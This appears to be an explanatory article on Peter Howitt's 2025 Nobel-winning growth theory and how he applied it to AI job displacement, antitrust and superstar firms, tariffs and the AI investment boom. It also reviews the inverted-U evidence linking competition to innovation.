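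The signatories did not ask for a pause in AI development or choose between policies. Silicon Canals pointed out that they left open who should pay for retraining and how workers should share in the gains. Howitt was more specific in his scattered remarks, though he gave no figures.

AI laws don't necessarily address the conflict he described. On the day of his news conference, California's governor signed a law on AI chatbots, which Inquirer called the first of its kind. It covers how chatbots interact with users and wouldn't affect an employer who replaces a call centre with software. Most of what Howitt proposed belongs in labour law, unemployment insurance and education budgets, and a government could do nearly all of it without an AI law.

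### Rich enough, but organised?

Money is unlikely to be the main obstacle to supporting workers who lose their jobs to AI. Suppose AI takes over the work of one American worker in ten without reducing output, and the government pays each displaced worker 60% of their old wage. Labour receives about 53% of output, so the cost is 0.1 × 0.6 × 53%, or about 3.2% of output. That is less than two years' growth at 2% a year. If half of all workers lost their jobs, the cost would be about 16% of output. That would be a lot to raise in taxes, but the economy would still produce as much as before.

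Howitt's doubts in 2026 were about politics. He told Nobel Prize Outreach that whether rich societies could organise themselves to take care of everyone was "a different matter altogether", and he called curbing the power of billionaires "a pretty daunting problem". The previous December he had warned that a majority left behind could block the technology, but now he was worried that a few people who had done very well out of it could block help for those left behind.

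## What did he think could stop growth from continuing?

Howitt worried most about the winners of earlier rounds of innovation. He said at the October news conference that disruptive outsiders end up "becoming the status quo" and then resist anyone who tries to disrupt them, according to The Brown Daily Herald. He also worried about closed markets, weaker support for research and the boom in AI investment, though he expected the technology to survive the boom.

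### How leading firms keep others out

Howitt named the same methods in his interviews with Carmichael and Segarra. A leading firm can buy a young company before it becomes a rival, which economists call a pre-emptive merger. It can build a patent thicket, so many overlapping patents that a newcomer can hardly avoid infringing one. It can also lobby politicians and regulators.

Pre-emptive mergers are hard to prevent because both firms gain. Suppose a monopolist earns $10 million a year, and a start-up is about to enter its market. Competition would push prices down, and each firm would earn $3 million a year. The monopolist would lose $7 million a year, so both firms gain if it buys the start-up for a price equivalent to between $3 million and $7 million a year. Customers lose the lower prices and whatever the start-up would have invented.

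Griffith and Van Reenen (2021) explain in *Product Market Competition, Creative Destruction and Innovation* why merger law is poorly suited to such deals. Competition authorities usually look at current market shares, and a start-up's share is tiny. An American agency also has to convince a judge that harm to competition is more likely than not. A 30% chance that the start-up would have overtaken the giant fails that test, even if losing that chance matters far more than a likely but small rise in prices.

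Howitt had made his argument about lobbying ten years before the prize, in a paper for the C.D. Howe Institute, a Canadian think tank. *Peter Howitt's Economic Policy Contributions at the C.D. Howe Institute* (Busby, 2025) reprinted parts of it. His main example was the Canadian cities that protected taxi companies against Uber. He argued that regulators often depend on established firms for information and come to adopt their views. He thought it might be better to let an obsolete firm fail and compensate the people hurt most. He also warned that too much compensation can "dull the innovative spirit", but gave no such warning when he praised flexicurity to Segarra.

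### Why competition can encourage innovation

Schumpeter thought governments should not enforce competition law very strictly. Firms innovate in the hope of a monopoly, so a government that breaks up monopolies gives them less reason to innovate. The 1992 model leads to the same conclusion because an innovation's value in it is proportional to the profit it earns. A policy that cuts the profit by a tenth cuts the value by a tenth, so firms do less research.

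Howitt told Brown University in December that he and Aghion had later found an opposing effect, which is usually stronger. This escape-competition effect appears once established firms can innovate too, because they compare what they would earn after innovating with what they already earn. Suppose two equally advanced firms share a market, and whichever gets ahead will earn $10 million a year. If they compete gently, each earns $5 million now and would gain $5 million by getting ahead. If they compete fiercely, each earns only $1 million now and would gain $9 million, so each has more incentive to innovate.

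Fierce competition has the opposite effect on a firm that has fallen behind, weakening its incentive to innovate, as Schumpeter argued. The firm earns nothing now, and catching up would bring it $5 million a year in the gentle market but only $1 million in the fierce one. Catching up would also give it a chance to take the lead later, so the contrast is weaker than these figures suggest.

Competition's overall effect on innovation depends on how often rivals are level, which competition also influences. When competition is weak, level firms have little reason to innovate, so they stay level for a long time, and more competition would push them to innovate. When it is fierce, one firm soon pulls ahead and the other has little reason to catch up, so most industries consist of a leader and a laggard, and more competition mainly discourages the laggards. Innovation should therefore rise with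 competition up to a point and then fall, in an inverted U.

### The 2005 study

Howitt and four other economists looked for this curve in British data in *Competition and Innovation* (Aghion, Bloom and colleagues, 2005). They followed 311 firms listed on the London Stock Exchange, in 17 industries, from 1973 to 1994. They measured innovation by the number of patents, giving more weight to patents that other patents cited often. They measured competition as 1 minus the average profit margin, after the cost of capital, so 1 means perfect competition and 0.9 means that firms keep 10% of their sales as profit. Averaging by industry and year gave them 354 observations.

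Patenting rose with competition until margins were down to about 5%, close to the median, and fell as competition increased further. By the study's coefficients, an industry with a 10% margin would produce about 64% as many weighted patents as it would at the peak, and one with no margin about 56%.

A successful invention also raises a firm's margin, which could make it look as if weak competition had caused the invention. To get around this, Aghion and colleagues used policies that changed competition in different industries at different times: the privatisations of the Thatcher years, the European single market, and interventions by Britain's Monopolies and Mergers Commission. The curve barely changed. It was also steeper in industries where firms were technologically close, as the theory predicts. Measuring innovation by research spending gave the same shape, but the result wasn't statistically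 significant, since few British firms reported research spending before 1990.

Howitt's summary for Brown University, that the escape-competition effect dominates "in many markets", fits these results. But the peak was near the median, so roughly half of the observations were on the falling side, where more competition went with fewer patents. The study supports strict enforcement in industries with little competition much more strongly than strict enforcement everywhere. That may be enough for antitrust policy, because the most disputed mergers tend to be in markets that already have little competition, as Kai-Uwe Kühn, a former chief economist of the European Commission's competition department, has argued, according to Griffith and Van Reenen.

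### What later tests found

Two days after the prize, the statistician Andrew Gelman questioned the curve in a blog post, *Questions about statistical claims in paper from recent Nobel prize winners* (2025). He thought the points in the study's main chart, taken by themselves, looked like a line that rises and then flattens. The study had fitted a quadratic, which can't level off and stay level.

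Gelman (2025), in *Reconsidering of "Competition and Innovation"*, then reanalysed the data with a more flexible curve and still found an inverted U, with a probability of over 99% that the curve rises and then falls. But this result depends on the assumption that every industry's curve has the same shape, and he remained concerned about how well patents measure innovation and profit margins measure competition.

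Results from other countries vary more. Hashmi (2013), in *Competition and Innovation*, found a mildly negative relationship between the two among listed American manufacturers. Hashmi suggested that British rivals may have been closer to each other in technology, which would make the escape-competition effect stronger there. A Spanish study that Griffith and Van Reenen review found a positive relationship and suggested that fear of bankruptcy pushes even laggards to innovate.

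Research on single industries is easier to interpret, though harder to generalise. Igami and Uetake studied hard disk drive makers and estimated that innovation increases as the number of firms rises from one to three, but found no clear pattern beyond that. Goettler and Gordon estimated that Intel would have innovated about 4% more if its rival AMD had not existed, but that customers were still better off with AMD because prices were lower.

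Griffith and Van Reenen conclude that the inverted U has held up reasonably well, and that competition helps innovation more often than it harms it. Griffith co-wrote the 2005 study, so she isn't neutral about it, but their review includes the unfavourable results. The case for preventing monopoly looks stronger than the case that many industries have too much competition.

### Does the prize support tougher antitrust?

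Economists were soon arguing over what the prize meant for antitrust. Brian Albrecht, chief economist of the International Center for Law & Economics, set out one view in its *What Competition Scholars Should Know About the 2025 Economics Nobel* and expanded it about a week later. In *Contestability matters more than concentration*, Albrecht (2025) argued that the test of competition is whether a newcomer with something better could displace the leader, and that counting firms and adding up market shares is a poor guide to this. An industry may be concentrated because one firm has shut out its rivals, or because one firm keeps making the best product. In his view, breaking up a firm that leads because its product is best would punish innovation.

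The Sling's *Deciphering the Meaning of This Year's Nobel Prize in Economics* replied that Albrecht was attacking a straw man. Concentration can create a presumption against a merger in an American court, but the firms can rebut it, and in monopoly cases market power isn't illegal by itself. The Sling also quoted Aghion, who had told the New York Times that AI needed competition policy so that successful innovators would not stifle their rivals. It pointed to the 2005 curve, on which innovation falls as competition weakens. That is a fair reading of the curve's direction, but the British industries had margins of about 15% at most, so the data provide little evidence about outright monopoly.

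Howitt's comments partly support each of them. He agreed with Albrecht about what regulators should look at, telling Carmichael that competition policy concentrates too much on prices when firms often compete through better products. But he wanted more enforcement. In October he said the United States had risked "too much unregulated monopoly power", with "a somewhat stifling effect" on innovation. In December he told Brown University that rich countries should probably enforce antitrust law more vigorously.

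Albrecht accepts that Aghion and Howitt lean this way but says a model doesn't belong to its creators, and anyone can work out what it implies. This is a good principle, but applying it weakens one of his own arguments. He says the threat of displacement in the Aghion–Howitt framework keeps leading firms innovating. It can't in the 1992 model, because leaders do no research. The idea that it does comes from the later work on escaping competition, which is also the basis of Howitt's case for enforcement.

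Their sharpest disagreement is about superstar firms, the few that hold a large and growing share of their industry's sales. Howitt told Carmichael that he blames them for much of the slowdown in American productivity growth, because the top one, two or three firms in many industries have gained so much market share since about 2000. Albrecht and Ryan Decker compared industries and found no correlation between rising markups (prices relative to costs) and falling rates of business entry, exit and job turnover. If superstar firms were keeping newcomers out, the two should go together. This finding isn't decisive, since a dominant firm can block rivals without raising its prices, but it makes Howitt's explanation of the slowdown less secure than his general case against monopoly.

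### What this implies for AI developers

Howitt expected the companies that build large language models to collect a lot of the profits from AI, even though he saw the models as intermediate products. That gives competition authorities two kinds of market to watch. In the market for models, his theory supports keeping several developers closely matched and leaving room for new ones. In the markets that use models, a developer could do harm even if it had strong rivals. Suppose a start-up can build a legal research tool on a developer's model for $5 million and expects to earn $8 million. If the developer can later take half of those earnings by raising the price of access or copying the tool, the start-up can expect only $4 million and won't build it. The Sling describes a similar danger, that a dominant search engine could favour its own AI tool when answering users' questions.

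Howitt didn't make these applications of his argument himself in the interviews. He didn't accuse any AI developer of blocking competitors, say that the industry was too concentrated, or propose breaking up a company. Aghion's comment to the New York Times was more direct than anything Howitt said about competition in AI.

### Closed markets

Tariffs reduce the reward for innovation by shrinking the inventor's market. For example, a Canadian firm that can develop a product for $9 million will go ahead if it expects to earn $2 million from it at home and $8 million in the United States. If an American tariff cuts the expected U.S. earnings to $5 million, the total falls to $7 million and the firm drops the project. If the firm can find European customers worth another $3 million, the project becomes profitable again.

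Howitt gave Canada much the same advice. According to CTV News, he said that if one partner closes its market, a country should go out of its way to find others, and he called this the biggest lesson of his research for a country like Canada. He advised against retaliation, telling Carmichael that Canada would be "punching itself in the eye" with tariffs of its own because a tariff usually hurts the country that imposes it as well. He admitted that not retaliating is politically hard. He didn't discuss the usual argument for retaliation, which is that the threat of it might make the other side back down.

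He also said that trade spreads knowledge of new technologies and that imports keep domestic firms "on their toes". The evidence on the effect of imports is mixed. Griffith and Van Reenen report that when Chinese imports surged, the most exposed firms in 12 European countries took out more patents, but exposed firms in the United States took out fewer. The inverted U could explain the difference if American markets were already more competitive than European ones. The evidence that larger export markets encourage innovation is more consistent, so Howitt's argument about market size is better supported than his argument about imports.

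### "Dark clouds ahead"

The Canadian Press, in a report carried by CTV News, said Howitt warned of "dark clouds ahead" as trade disruptions continued. The Brown Daily Herald instead reported that he was talking about cooperation between universities, businesses and government, which he said he hoped would continue, "although I see dark clouds ahead".

The student newspaper's version is more convincing because it prints the whole clause, including the hope threatened by the clouds. AllMind AI's *Peter Howitt, Canadian Nobel Prize winner, on building the economy*, an automated summary of a Globe and Mail article by Shannon Proudfoot (2025), also links the phrase to research. It says he was referring to hostility between the US government and academic researchers, and it reports his criticism of tariffs separately. He may have used the phrase twice that day, since The Canadian Press also spoke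 to him in the morning. The fullest record is the news conference video posted by Brown University.

Aghion used a phrase similar to Howitt's "dark clouds" on the same day, at a different event. He was concerned about trade, and told reporters that American protectionism was "not good for world growth and innovation". Howitt shared that concern, but by "dark clouds" he probably meant the problems facing universities.

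The model helps explain why he would worry about tariffs, which reduce the profit from an innovation, and weaker public research, which makes innovations harder to find and so lowers λ. With the earlier illustrative numbers, a 10% fall in λ would cut growth from 1.9% to about 1.7% a year if the number of researchers stayed the same. Growth would probably fall further, because research would pay less and some researchers would leave.

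Private firms are unlikely to fill the gap, because they can't charge for most of what others learn from basic research. Howitt did give Segarra the example of Bell Labs, the research arm of the American telephone monopoly, which paid academics to do some of it. Some of that work led to Nobel prizes. The example is awkward for an advocate of competition, because a monopoly could afford research that a firm with close rivals might have cut. He also warned that universities can get too close to business, since academic research isn't supposed to be for profit.

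### The investment boom

In October, Howitt said the economy was in a "big shakeout period", according to CTV News. He seems to have meant the early race among firms in a new industry, although economists often use "shakeout" for the later stage when most of them fail. He told Segarra that everybody is investing to become a leader in the new technology, but that the spending has not yet raised productivity.

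In November he was blunter, telling Carmichael that the AI boom would end in "a huge number of bankruptcies and collapses", like the nineteenth-century railway boom and the dot-com boom of the 1990s. But he also said that somebody would emerge with a really productive technology. He found it unusual that so many investors agreed it was a bubble and expected to get out in time. He pointed out that they can't all do so, because every seller needs a buyer.

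A technology can stay in use after the investors who paid for it lose their money. Suppose a railway costs $100 million to build and earns $4 million a year instead of the $10 million its owners expected. The company goes bankrupt, someone buys the line for $40 million and earns 10% a year, and the trains keep running. This may work less well for AI, because the chips in a data centre are out of date within a few years, while a railway line lasts for decades. The buildings, the power connections and the knowledge of how to train models would survive a crash better than the chips.

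Bankruptcies wouldn't prove that the investment had been a mistake either. If ten companies each spend $10 billion pursuing a market worth $150 billion, and one of them wins all of it, the other nine lose everything they spent, but together the ten have spent $100 billion to create something worth $150 billion. If twenty companies do the same, they spend $200 billion, and the investment as a whole loses money.

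Spending grew sharply after Howitt made these comments. Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (2026) put planned capital spending for 2026 at about $220 billion for Amazon, up to $205 billion for Alphabet, about $170 billion for Microsoft and up to $145 billion for Meta. That adds up to as much as $740 billion. The four companies spent about $410 billion in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* (2026). Not all of this is for AI, but AI accounts for most of the increase.

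The boom has pushed Alphabet and Meta into negative free cash flow, according to The Next Web's *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out* (2026). Their businesses no longer bring in enough cash to cover both running costs and investment, so they have to draw on savings or raise money from outside. Both are still very profitable, and a bad bet on AI would hurt them but not necessarily ruin them, whereas most failed railways and dot-com firms had no other business to fall back on. If Howitt's wave of bankruptcies comes, it is more likely to hit smaller AI developers, data-centre builders and their lenders.

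Howitt thought Canada would cope with a crash as well as any country, because it regulates its banks conservatively. But a crash could also revive his first worry. The strongest companies could buy failing rivals cheaply, and authorities find it hard to block the purchase of a firm that would otherwise close. The AI industry could be left with a useful technology and very few firms able to challenge its leaders.
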